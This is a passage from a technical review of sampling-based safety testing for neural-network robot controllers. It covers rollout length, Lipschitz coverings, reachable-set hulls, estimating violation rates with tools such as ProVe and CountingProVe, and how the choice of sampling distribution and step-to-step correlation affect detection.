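A rollout of 100 steps with two random disturbances per step has 200 random inputs, plus the starting state. How hard a failure is to find depends on how many of those disturbances have to take particular values. Few failures depend on the exact value of all 200, so testing is less hopeless than the cube calculation would suggest.

Suppose a robot crashes only after k particular disturbances in a row, such as five strong gusts from the left, and each has probability q, independently of the others. The probability that the next k steps produce this sequence is qᵏ. If q is 10% and k is 5, this is one in 100,000. Each additional gust required makes the sequence ten times rarer, so the number of rollouts needed to observe a crash grows exponentially with k.

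A longer rollout also gives the sequence more chances to occur. In T steps it can begin at T − k + 1 different steps, so the probability of a crash is at most (T − k + 1)qᵏ. The exact probability is a little lower because sequences can overlap, for instance when six gusts come in a row.

| Steps per rollout | Probability of a crash | Rollouts for 95% detection | Total simulated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
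| 5 | 0.001% | about 300,000 | 1.5 million |
| 100 | 0.086% | about 3,500 | 350,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.89% | about 330 | 330,000 |

In this case, lengthening each rollout from 5 to 100 steps cuts the total simulation work by more than three-quarters. Lengthening it further to 1,000 steps saves almost no more work, because nearly every step in a 100-step rollout is already a possible starting point.

For a rule such as "never collide", a longer rollout can't lower the violation rate if the starting states and disturbances keep the same distribution. Any collision in the first five steps is also a collision in the first 100. Widening an interval, by contrast, can lower the rate because the added part may be safe.

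Longer rollouts can still waste computation. If the robot can crash only in its first five steps, because of a bad starting position, 100-step rollouts take 20 times as much computation as 5-step ones and reveal no more failures, so a tester with a fixed number of simulated steps can run only a twentieth as many rollouts. Faults that build up slowly require long rollouts, because a short one ends before the crash. A pilot run that records the time of each failure can help the tester choose the length, although it cannot detect failures that would occur after its last step.

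### Turning samples into a proof

To prove that no violations lie between the sampled points, the tester needs samples that leave no large part of the region empty and a limit on how fast the output can change with the input.

The limit is called a Lipschitz constant, L. It guarantees that if two inputs are a distance r apart, their margins differ by at most L × r. (A positive margin means that the controller obeys the rule.) The samples form a covering with radius ρ if every input in the region lies within a distance ρ of at least one sample. Take any untested input and its nearest sample. The margin at the untested input is at least the sample's margin minus Lρ. If, therefore,

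smallest sampled margin > L × ρ,

every margin in the region is positive and the property is proved. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, calls this a violation-free guarantee from finitely many samples.

The two-input network is simple enough to try this on. Its margin changes fastest where both ReLUs are on, by 10 per unit of d and 1 per unit of g, so L is √101, or about 10.05. The region here has d from 0 to 0.05 and g from 0 to 1, with ten samples at d = 0.025 and g = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Every input in the region is within 0.056 of a sample, so Lρ is about 0.56. The network's margin is 0.875 at the first nine samples and 0.8 at the last. All ten margins exceed 0.56, which proves that the robot never drives forward in this region.

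If the region extends to d = 0.1, the method fails no matter how many samples the tester uses. The network still never prefers "forward" in this region, but the two actions tie at the corner d = 0.1, g = 1. The margin there is zero, so samples close to the corner cannot have a margin above Lρ. This kind of proof requires a controller that obeys the rule with a positive margin everywhere in the region.

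The next obstacle is the number of points. On a grid with spacing h, where each sample sits in the centre of a small cube, the farthest inputs are at the cube's corners, at a distance of h√d/2. The condition becomes

h < 2m / (L√d),

where m is the smallest sampled margin and d is the number of inputs. A box with sides of length 1 needs about (1/h)ᵈ points. With L at 10 and m at 0.5, this comes to 225 points for two inputs, 6.4 million for five and about 10¹⁵ for ten. Halving the margin or doubling L multiplies the number by about 2ᵈ. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses a general form of the same count, in which (2D/ε)ᵈ balls of radius ε are always enough to cover a region of diameter D.

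Random samples can also form a covering, but it takes more of them. Divide the region into K equal cells and draw M samples. A given cell stays empty with probability (1 − 1/K)ᴹ, so the chance that at least one cell stays empty is at most K times that. To keep this chance below δ, the tester needs about K × ln(K/δ) samples. With ten cells along each input and δ at 5%, this is 760 samples for the 100 cells of a two-input region and 1.45 million for the 100,000 cells of a five-input region. A random sample may also land in a corner of its cell, which doubles the covering radius compared with a sample in the centre. *A Variance-Based Analysis of Sample Complexity for Grid Coverage* (2025) treats this as a version of the coupon collector problem, which asks how many random coupons a person must draw to own every kind, and argues that the classical answer often overestimates the number of samples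 needed.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) apply coverings to inputs whose probability distribution is only partly known. They prove error limits for ReLU networks when the covering is dense enough, and demonstrate the method on the five-input ACAS Xu networks.

The tester also has to know L, which samples alone cannot determine. The steepest change between two sampled points shows only that L is at least that large. For a ReLU network, multiplying the largest stretching factor of each layer's weights gives a safe upper limit, but this is often far above the true value. It also requires access to the weights, so the controller is no longer a black box. Because a covering uses this extra information, it is not subject to the limit of about 1/p samples that Birbil and Chi proved for random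 testing.

In a rollout, the distance between two neighbouring states can grow at each step. If each step can multiply it by 1.1, 100 steps can multiply it by almost 14,000, and the covering has to be finer by the same factor. Goyal and Duggirala note in *NeuralExplorer* that verification methods which combine simulations with limits on this growth may need exponentially more simulations as the number of dimensions grows.

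Some rollouts have no finite Lipschitz constant L. A ReLU network's scores change continuously, but the chosen action jumps when one score overtakes another, so two nearly identical starting states can send a robot around different sides of an obstacle. Contact with objects also causes jumps. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a study of simulators written as program code, gives a covering guarantee for models with a Lipschitz constant and notes that it doesn't apply to a wall, because motion changes abruptly on impact.

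### Sampled reachable sets

Some safety questions concern the reachable set, which is all the states that a machine can reach. A tester can estimate this set from samples. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) analyses one method for doing so. The tester draws M inputs, computes the output for each, and takes the convex hull of the outputs, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The tester then pads the hull by a distance ε on every side. If the padded hull contains the whole reachable set and no unsafe states, the system is safe.

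Their theorem limits the chance that the padded hull leaves something out. The argument runs as follows:

1. Cover the boundary of the input region with balls of radius ε/(2L). Let D be the number of balls.
2. Let Λ be the smallest probability that one sample lands within ε/(2L) of a given boundary point. All M samples miss a particular ball with probability at most (1 − Λ)ᴹ.
3. The probability that at least one ball receives no sample is at most D(1 − Λ)ᴹ.
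4. If every ball has a sample, each boundary input is within ε/L of one. Its output is then within ε of a sampled output, so the padding covers it.

The theorem doesn't involve a violation rate, because L rules out the tiny pockets of violations that make ordinary random testing uncertain. The result is still probabilistic, with a probability of error of at most D(1 − Λ)ᴹ.

Sampling only the boundary saves many samples, but it requires the extreme outputs to come from boundary inputs. On the interval from −1 to 1, for example, the function x² equals 1 at both ends, but its lowest value, 0, is in the middle. A ReLU network can behave the same way, for example by computing an absolute value. Sampling the whole region removes this requirement but takes more samples.

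Lew and colleagues tested the method on a system with two state variables and a controller with two layers of five ReLUs. Taking L as 1 and the padding as 0.02, they calculated that 1,400 samples on the boundary of the starting region were enough for the padded hull to contain every reachable state with at least 99.99% probability. Their limit on D grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the calculated number of samples would be much larger for controllers with many inputs.

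The hull can also cause false alarms. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the hull of both paths includes the obstacle. An overlap between the hull and the unsafe states is therefore inconclusive until the tester finds an unsafe sample.

Later work gets more out of each sample when the system is smooth. In the 2021 theorem, the error is proportional to the distance δ between a boundary input and its nearest sample. Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, prove a limit proportional to δ²:

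error ≤ ½ (L/r + H) δ².

r is the radius of a ball that can roll along both sides of the input region's boundary without getting stuck in a corner, and H limits how fast the slope of the output changes. If L = r = 1 and H = 0, then δ = 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.005, compared with 0.1 under the older rule.

The method was applied to a spacecraft with an unknown payload mass and an unknown constant force, three uncertain numbers in total. With the new limit, 100 samples are enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.025, while the older limit requires 3,300. Planning a safe path then takes about 0.2 seconds instead of more than 25 seconds.

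Halving the error still requires a larger increase in samples when the controller has more inputs. With m inputs, it takes about 2^((m−1)/2) times as many samples, ignoring a logarithmic factor, compared with 2^(m−1) under the older rule. For 13 inputs, the factors are 64 and 4,096. The result also excludes many of the controllers in this field, because they are ReLU networks, whose slope changes abruptly at some points. A box-shaped input region has sharp corners, so the tester must first enclose it in a rounded shape, which makes the region slightly larger.

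*Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (2023) considers disturbances that change over time. For sufficiently smooth systems, it replaces choosing a disturbance at every moment with choosing a point on a sphere with one dimension fewer than the state. A longer time span then adds no inputs to the search, although the error bound may still grow with time.

### Experiments that vary region size or dimension

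Few published experiments take one trained controller, widen its input region and count the violations found with a fixed number of samples. Marchesini and colleagues compared narrow and wide regions, but they used the regions to penalise unsafe behaviour during training. Their results show which robots learned better but don't establish which region is better for testing.

Research on ordinary software has varied the number of inputs more often, though mostly at low values. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) covers methods that place each new test away from earlier ones. It found 73 studies with simulations, whose programs had between 1 and 15 inputs. 96% of them included programs with two inputs, 42% with three and 32% with four. Most of the simulations used an artificial failure region with a chosen failure rate, and only one study went as low as 0.001%. Fixing the rate removes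 the effect shown in the cube calculation, where p falls as the number of inputs grows.

The closest measurements are of reachable sets. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) measures how far the hull of the sampled end states falls short of a reference set. It covers systems with four, six and eight state variables, with up to 3,000 samples, and compares uniform sampling with adversarial sampling, which alters earlier starting states to push the hull outwards. With both methods, the error falls as a power of the number of samples, but more slowly for systems with more state variables. The table shows the increase in samples needed to halve the error, calculated from the fitted rates.

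| State variables | Uniform sampling | Adversarial sampling | Reduction in error from adversarial sampling at 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 times | 5 times | 59% |
| 6 | 14 times | 11 times | 21% |
| 8 | 25 times | 21 times | 13% |

Each extra state variable raises the uniform factor by about 32%, whereas a worst-case covering would double it. The measured growth is therefore exponential but much slower than the theory allows. Three dimensions are weak evidence of a trend, and the reference set is itself approximated from samples.

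With 100 samples or fewer, adversarial sampling had errors 1% to 17% larger than those of uniform sampling, because half of its samples are altered copies of the same states. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a simulated robot arm. Adversarial sampling was more efficient in every dimension tested, but its convergence also slowed as the number of state variables grew.

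These experiments measure the distance between two sets, not the detection probability. A hull can be slightly too small everywhere and still show that a robot reaches a large unsafe area, or be accurate almost everywhere and miss the one corner that touches a wall.

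## Estimating how much of the region is unsafe

One confirmed violation is enough to show that a controller breaks a safety rule, but some tasks require the violation rate. Learned controllers rarely satisfy a broad rule such as "do not go forward near an obstacle" across the whole region it covers. Nearly all of them therefore fail a yes-or-no test, so the test doesn't help an engineer choose between them.

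Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained collision-avoidance controllers for aircraft and picked six that had all earned the maximum reward. On two rules, "never turn left when an intruder is close on the left" and its mirror image, their violation rates ranged from about 50% to about 5%. The researchers also compared each controller's choices with the correct actions in a set of dangerous situations. The estimated collision rate fell in the same order, from 14.2% to 0.7%, so the violation rate correctly ranked controllers that had identical rewards.

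Training can also use the estimated violation rate. Robots usually receive a fixed penalty for each collision, so they have to collide often before they learn much. Marchesini and colleagues instead sampled the region of a safety rule whenever the robot was in a situation that the rule covered, and subtracted the estimated violation rate from the reward. In an arena not seen in training, robots trained this way had a mean collision cost of 17.9, compared with 25.5 for the fixed penalty and 52.0 for no penalty. They reached more targets than the fixed-penalty robots (7.7 against 6.4) but fewer than the unpenalised ones (10.0). Training needs many such estimates, so methods that take minutes for each one are too slow.

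### The estimate and its error

If k of n samples are violations, the estimate of p is k/n. Each sample counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent samples divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is therefore

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For the five draws from the two-input network, where p is 25%, the standard error is 19 percentage points, so an error of only five points was lucky. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

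About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of p, as long as the run contains a fair number of both violations and safe inputs. The tester doesn't know p, but can usually calculate the standard error using the estimate instead. If a run finds no violations, however, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the tester needs a different kind of bound.

Hoeffding's inequality avoids the problem because it holds for every p. It limits the probability that the estimate is wrong by e or more to 2·exp(−2ne²). To keep that probability at or below δ, the tester needs

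n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2e²).

| Largest acceptable error, e | Samples for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 185 |
| 5 points | 738 |
| 1 point | 18,445 |
| 0.1 point | about 1.84 million |

As with the detection formula, the network's number of inputs does not affect how many samples are needed. Because the formula here has to hold for every p, it requires more samples than necessary. The standard error suggests that about 9,600 samples are enough for an error of one percentage point if p is 50%, and about 1,800 if p is 5%.

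Ranking controllers takes fewer samples when their rates are far apart. The two closest of the six aircraft controllers differ by about five percentage points, so an error below 2.5 points on each estimate is enough to rank all six. That accuracy requires about 4,400 samples per controller when the 5% risk is divided among the six estimates.

To compare two similar controllers, the tester should run both on the same inputs. Suppose their violation rates are 20% and 18%, with only the first controller unsafe on 3% of the region and only the second unsafe on 1%. With 10,000 separate samples for each controller, the standard error of the difference is 0.55 points. With 10,000 shared samples, the inputs that both controllers handle alike cancel out, and the standard error drops to 0.20 points, a tenth of the two-point difference.

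### Relative error

An error of one percentage point is small if p is 50%, but it makes the estimate useless if p is 0.01%, so for low rates the relevant measure is the error as a share of p. Dividing the standard error by p gives √((1 − p)/(np)), which is close to 1/√(np) when p is small. Since np is the expected number of violations found, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 violations.

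| Violation rate p | Samples for a standard error of 1 point | Samples for a relative standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 100 |
| 10% | 900 | 900 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 99,900 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 999,900 |

As the unsafe rate falls, the absolute target takes fewer samples to meet and the relative target takes more. At a rate of 0.01%, a single sample meets the absolute target, even though its estimate is almost always zero. Measuring the rate to within a tenth of its value takes a million samples. Hoeffding's inequality is unsuitable here because it has to allow for rates near 50%. It requires 18 billion samples for an error of 0.001 percentage points, which is a tenth of this rate.

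A tester who wants to know whether one controller fails twice as often as another has to choose a sample size that keeps the relative error small, which takes many more samples than detecting a violation.

### Computing the rate without sampling

ProVe, the tool that Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli introduced with their aircraft experiment, computes the violation rate by analysing whole boxes of inputs. It starts with an interval for each input and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each unit's value. Multiplying an interval by a positive weight keeps its ends in order, and multiplying by a negative weight swaps them. A ReLU replaces any negative end with zero.

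ProVe then compares the intervals of the action scores. If the forbidden action's highest possible score is below another action's lowest, the controller never chooses it in that box, so the whole box is safe. If the forbidden action's lowest score is above the highest score of every other action, every input in the box is a violation. When the intervals overlap, ProVe splits the box in two and repeats the check on each half.

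In the two-input network, for example, both "forward" and "turn" can score anything from 0 to 1 over the whole region, with d from 0 to 0.2 and g from 0 to 1, so the region is undecided. ProVe can cut it at d = 0.1. In the lower half, "forward" scores at most 0.5 and "turn" at least 0.5, so that half is safe if a tie counts as safe. The upper half is still undecided, and cutting it into finer and finer grids gives the following results, as shares of the whole region.

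| Grid on the upper half | Certainly violations | Undecided | Violation rate lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5% and 37.5% |
| 4 × 4 | 18.8% | 12.5% | 18.8% and 31.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 21.9% | 6.3% | 21.9% and 28.1% |
| 64 × 64 | 24.6% | 0.8% | 24.6% and 25.4% |

The undecided boxes lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. In this network the boundary is a line, so halving the undecided share doubles the number of undecided boxes. With m inputs, halving the share multiplies the number of boxes by up to about 2^(m−1), which is 16 for five inputs and 4,096 for 13. Sampling needs four times as many samples to halve its error, regardless of m. Splitting is therefore better than sampling for two inputs, roughly equal for three, and increasingly worse for more, unless the boundary runs through only a small part of the region.

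The intervals can also be far too wide on real networks. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) gives an example in which an output varied over a range of about 0.009 across the whole input region, while the interval tool Neurify could guarantee only a range of 11. The paper instead samples 20 points in each box and uses the lowest and highest outputs as its bounds. This gave a range of 0.006, which is slightly too narrow, so the result is no longer a proof. ProVe keeps the guaranteed intervals and makes up for their width by processing very many small boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. It took about 19 minutes to check 15 ACAS properties, compared with seven hours for Neurify.

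Splitting could go on forever at the boundary, so ProVe stops at a precision ε that the user sets. For the navigation robot, Corsi and his co-authors set ε to the precision of the laser sensor. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, 2023) shows that ProVe's worst-case time and memory grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

In return, the search gives the engineer a list of unsafe boxes, which a count of random violations cannot provide. A machine can check its current observation against the list before it acts. For a robot arm with a low violation rate, the search took less than 0.01 seconds, the length of one movement step. At a violation rate of about 12%, it took around a second, which is too slow.

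### Why counting is harder than deciding

Anyone who can count violations can also decide whether one exists, by checking whether the count is zero. Counting is therefore at least as hard as deciding, and computer scientists believe that it is much harder. Deciding is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved by turning logical formulas into networks. Marzari and colleagues noticed that this construction gives exactly one violation for each solution of the formula. A program that counts violations would therefore also count solutions, which is a standard example of a #P-complete problem. (#P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has.)

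Exact counting takes much longer than checking whether any violation exists. On three ACAS Xu networks that break the φ2 rule, a leading verifier found a violation in about eight seconds, and it proved two others safe in under a minute and a half. Marzari and colleagues built an exact counter that uses a verifier to check whether each box contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input, then splits the box if it contains both. The counter did not finish within its 24-hour limit on any ACAS Xu network they tested. It took three to four hours on small networks with two inputs and failed on similar ones with five.

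Their approximate method, CountingProVe, avoids examining the whole region:

1. Sample the current box and collect the violations.
2. Cut the box along one input at the median of those violations, so that each side holds about half of them.
3. Keep one side, chosen at random, and discard the other.
4. After s cuts, when the remaining box is small enough, count its violations exactly. Express them as a share of the original region and multiply by 2ˢ.
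5. Multiply the result by 2^(−β), a small reduction for safety.

A violation survives s random choices with probability 2^(−s), however uneven the cuts are. The result of step 4 is therefore correct on average, and step 5 lowers the average to 2^(−β) × p. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative number exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c, so one run gives a value above p with probability at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe repeats the procedure t times and keeps the smallest value, which is too high with probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 0.8%, so the smallest value is a lower limit on p with 99% confidence. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs and subtracting the result from 100% gives an upper limit.

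The reduction in step 5 makes low violation rates hard to measure. Because 2^(−0.02) is 0.986, the method typically certifies at most 98.6% of the region as safe, even if a controller has no violations, so the upper limit on the unsafe share is at least about 1.4%. In the published results, the upper limits for five networks with no violations were higher, between 2.3% and 2.9%. For network 4.9, whose exact rate is 0.15%, the interval was 0.10% to 2.61%. Lowering the minimum upper limit to 0.1% would take about 4,850 repetitions instead of 350, and 350 already took four hours per network.

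Plain sampling does better than CountingProVe on this benchmark. A million uniform samples take half a second, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives an error of at most 0.16 percentage points at 99% confidence. CountingProVe's intervals are 2.8 points wide on average. It is also slower, and because both guarantees are probabilistic, it offers no extra certainty to make up for the wider intervals.

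Guaranteed limits require a proof about every box that counts towards them. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes PV, a tool that keeps guaranteed lower and upper limits on the rate and narrows them as it splits boxes. It can stop once the limits show whether, for example, p is below 1%, and leave the remaining boxes undecided. On a set of ACAS Xu problems, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

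The undecided share can remain large. In the ACAS Xu tests by Li and colleagues, between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability was undecided. Their lower limit on the violation rate for network 1.6 was 0%, so that network may have no violations. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the undecided share was between 8% and 65%.

### How closely sampling matched ProVe

Marchesini and colleagues compared sampling with a formal calculation. They saved ten navigation controllers at random moments during training and measured each one's violation rate on three rules, once with ProVe and once with each of three sample sizes. The table gives the averages over the ten controllers.

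| Rule | ProVe | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in front: do not go forward | 81.48% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.17% |
| Obstacle on the left: do not turn left | 73.9% | 73.5% | 73.63% | 73.65% |
| Obstacle on the right: do not turn right | 74.2% | 73.6% | 73.67% | 73.68% |
| Mean | 76.53% | 76.00% | 76.13% | 76.17% |
| Time | about 157 s | 0.053 s | 0.056 s | 0.060 s |

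The reported relative errors are 0.69% for 100 samples and 0.47% for 10,000, which correspond to 0.53 and 0.36 percentage points. Errors this small hardly matter when choosing between controllers or setting a training penalty, and sampling was about 2,600 times faster.

Each mean for 100 samples combines 30 estimates, so it can make 100 samples look more accurate than they are for a single test. A single estimate from 100 samples at these rates has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so a tester who measures one controller on one rule should expect to be off by up to eight points. For each rule, the mean from 100 samples is also within 0.2 points of the mean from 10,000, although sampling noise alone should typically separate them by more than a point. If the samples were independent, three matches this close would happen by chance about once in 2,400 tries. Perhaps the researchers averaged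 many repeated runs, which would explain both the close matches and why the reported spreads for 100 samples are only 0.1 to 0.6 points.

The remaining gap is harder to explain. If the 30 estimates are independent, the standard error of their mean is about 0.8 points at 100 samples and 0.08 at 10,000. The gap at 10,000 samples is 0.36 points, more than four standard errors, and all nine sampled averages are below ProVe's. This argument would be weaker if the same random inputs were reused for all ten controllers, because their errors would no longer cancel. The standard error could then be as large as 0.24 points, and chance could explain the gap.

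ProVe's undecided boxes could explain why its violation rate is higher than the sampled one only if the program counted some of them as violations. Its published definition of the rate counts only boxes that consist entirely of violations, so leaving out undecided boxes would make the figure too low. However, Marzari and colleagues warn that an incomplete verifier, one that can't decide every box, may inflate a count, and Corsi describes the basic version of ProVe as incomplete. If ProVe did count undecided boxes as violations, boxes filling 0.36% of the region would be enough to explain the gap.

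Rounding could have the same effect, because ProVe rounds the edges of its boxes to multiples of ε, and a count on a grid can differ from a volume. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, the two-input network breaks its rule at 550 of 2,121 points, or 25.9%, compared with an exact rate of 25%. The grid gives too much weight to the edge at d = 0.2, where almost every input is a violation. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Repeating the comparison with a million fresh samples per estimate would cut the noise below 0.01 percentage points, and repeating it with a smaller ε would show whether ProVe's figure changes.

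All of these rates are above 70%, so the study gives no evidence about rare violations. Fully trained controllers in the same work had average rates between 4% and 55%, but the researchers report only ProVe's figures for them. Using 10,000 samples would still measure a 4% rate to within about a twentieth of its value, but if the rate were 0.01%, it would often find no violations and give an estimate of zero.

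## Choosing where the samples come from

The same network can have a high violation rate under one sampling distribution and a low rate under another, because the distribution determines how often unsafe inputs are drawn. Uniform sampling draws from each part of the region in proportion to its volume, but the inputs a controller receives in use are not spread so evenly.

The two-input robot shows how large the difference can be. The table splits the robot's input region into three parts and compares uniform draws with draws from two invented workplaces. At site A, the robot mostly moves slowly, very close to shelves. At site B, it mostly meets obstacles slightly further away, while its target is still far off.

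| Part of the region | Violation rate in that part | Share of uniform draws | Share at site A | Share at site B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d up to 0.1 | 0% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| d above 0.1, g up to 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 8% | 20% |
| d above 0.1, g above 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 2% | 70% |
| Whole region | | 25% | 3.5% | 57.5% |

Each figure in the last row is the average violation rate across the three parts, weighted by the share of observations in each. For the two sites, this assumes that observations are evenly spread within each part. For the same network, a 95% chance of finding a violation takes 11 uniform draws, 85 observations from site A or 4 from site B.

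### Two different questions

Sampling uniformly from the input region estimates what fraction of it is unsafe. The tester needs only the network and the property, because the property applies to each decision separately, regardless of what happens next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls this step-wise verification and treats it as independent of the environment.

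Testers can estimate how often a controller will fail in use by sampling from the inputs observed in operation. Software engineers call the distribution of these inputs the operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing to find faults, which deliberately favours difficult cases, from testing to decide whether a system is reliable enough for a particular user. Two users of the same program can have different failure probabilities if one of them encounters the faulty inputs more often.

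Uniform sampling can exaggerate a problem, because much of the unsafe volume may consist of inputs that rarely occur in operation. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

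Uniform sampling can also miss a failure that is common in real use. Neighbouring laser beams often hit the same surface, so real readings tend to change gradually from one beam to the next. If a tester draws 11 readings independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that every neighbouring pair differs by at most 0.1 is below one in ten million. The test would almost never reveal a fault that appears only when the readings are that smooth.

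Operational data contain few examples of unusual situations, which may be the ones that a safety rule is for. They also go out of date when the machine moves to another site, or when an engineer retrains the controller, because a controller's actions determine much of what it observes next. It therefore makes sense to measure both rates. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021), in *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, trained boat controllers to a success rate above 95% in simulation and still checked their safety rules over whole boxes of inputs.

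One set of tests can serve several workplaces if the tester knows how often each kind of situation occurs in each workplace. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (2019) uses separate distributions for testing and for operation, and divides the possible conditions into parts, much like the table above. The tester measures the failure rate in each part once, then weights these rates by how often each part occurs in a given workplace. Weather records, for example, can supply these frequencies without the need to collect or label new images. The method works only if every part has been tested, because reweighting cannot supply a missing failure rate.

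### An experiment in which ordinary runs found no collisions

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024, revised 2026), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran ordinary episodes and a region-based analysis on the same controllers. Their simpler task is a grid world, where the controller moves one cell at a time towards a target and must avoid randomly placed obstacles. Its eight inputs are its own position with some added noise, readings from four sensors that report whether the neighbouring cells contain obstacles, and the target's position. The rule is that it must not move towards a detected obstacle. Moves are deterministic, so a controller that never breaks the rule cannot collide.

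The researchers trained controllers from five random seeds and took five snapshots from each, 25 in total. Each controller completed 500 episodes of 200 to 300 steps, or about 120,000 actions, and no controller collided. ProVe, a tool that analyses whole boxes of inputs, still found violations for every seed, at rates between 0.05% and 0.09%. When the researchers started new runs near the violating inputs, the controllers collided in about 1% to 2% of them.

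According to the detection formula, at a violation rate of 0.09%, about 3,330 independent uniform draws from the region that ProVe examined would find a violation with 95% probability, and at 0.05% about 5,990 would. Corsi and colleagues conclude that random sampling cannot find such inputs, citing how tightly they cluster in small parts of the region, but the chance of success with uniform draws depends only on the total volume of the violations. If the 120,000 actions had been independent uniform draws from that region, each controller would have produced between 60 and 108 violations on average, and the chance of seeing none would have been at most about 10⁻²⁶.

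The test therefore missed the violations largely because of where its states came from, not because it had too few. The states came from episodes in which the controller was steering, although the paper describes the collision rate as the result of random sampling from the entire state space. Training had also corrected the controller mainly on states of this kind, so the remaining violations were probably in states it seldom reached.

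This check depends on several assumptions:

- The published rates are percentages. The paper defines them that way, and a rate of 1.69 for the navigation robot in one of its tables could not be a fraction. If the grid-world figures were fractions after all, the violations would be a hundred times more common and even easier to find.
- ProVe's rates are roughly right. The paper describes ProVe as over-approximating the unsafe region, so the true rates may be lower. They would have to be at least 20 times lower before 120,000 uniform draws had a 5% chance of missing every violation.
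- Enough of the steps tested the rule, which applies only next to an obstacle. At a rate of 0.05%, about one step in twenty would have to be next to one to give 5,990 relevant steps.
- The draws are independent, which successive steps in an episode are not.

A uniform draw may also combine a position, sensor readings and a target that never occur together in an episode. The collisions in the new runs show that at least some of the violations lead to real failures when the controller starts nearby.

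The other task used a simulated TurtleBot 4 with 17 inputs, 15 of them laser readings. The results for five controllers were as follows.

| Seed | Violation rate | Collisions in ordinary runs | Collisions in runs started near violations | Uniform draws for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 2% | 23% | 213 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1% | 17% | 157 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 2% | 21% | 106 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 1% | 20% | 142 |
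| 4 | 0.8% | 1% | 19% | 373 |

The collision rate rose from 1–2% to 17–23%. The starting rate was low partly because the researchers kept only controllers that collided in at most 3% of ordinary runs. For four controllers trained with a different algorithm, TD3, the rate also rose, from 1–2% to 12–34%.

To test whether the starting positions were simply difficult for any robot, Corsi and colleagues started the other four controllers near the violations of seed 0. These controllers collided in only 1% to 3% of runs. Each controller thus had its own weak spots, so a tester cannot reuse one controller's list of violations to show that another is safe. In the grid world, the unsafe cells moved even between snapshots of one controller taken 20 training episodes apart.

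The two grid-world results can both be correct, because the controllers collided very rarely, if at all, in ordinary episodes but also had unsafe inputs that could matter if their surroundings changed. A tester who cares about both kinds of failure can take half the samples from the region and half from operation. The chance that a sample is a violation is then at least half the larger of the two violation rates, so the mixed test needs at most about twice as many samples to find a violation as the better source alone. The tester should still count the violations from each source separately, because each count estimates a different rate.

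### Why the steps of a rollout count for less

Successive steps of a rollout are not independent, because little changes between them. The aquatic drone, for example, chooses an action ten times a second and travels at no more than three metres a second, so it moves at most 30 centimetres between decisions.

Many reliability calculations ignore dependence between successive inputs. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) assumes that these inputs are independent, so that the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. That is reasonable for photographs that different people upload to a face-recognition service, but not for consecutive observations of one robot. Zhao warns that dependence can make 2,000 observations far less informative than 2,000 independent trials.

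The longer violations last, the less consecutive steps reveal compared with the same number of independent samples. Suppose that 0.1% of a robot's steps are violations, and that they come in unbroken runs of ten steps on average. A test of 3,000 steps contains three violations on average, which would give a 95% chance of detecting at least one if they were independent. Because they come in runs, the test contains only 0.3 runs on average and has about a 26% chance of detecting a violation. The tester needs about ten times as many steps, or 30,000, to reach 95%.

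Correlation between consecutive steps harms estimates of the violation rate more than it harms detection. If violations are rare and each run of consecutive violations has the same chance of ending at every step, runs with an average length of c increase the variance of the estimate by a factor of 2c − 1. When c is 10, the factor is 19, so 3,000 steps give an estimate only as precise as one from about 158 independent draws. Shuffling the log before analysing it does not help, because the near-duplicates remain.

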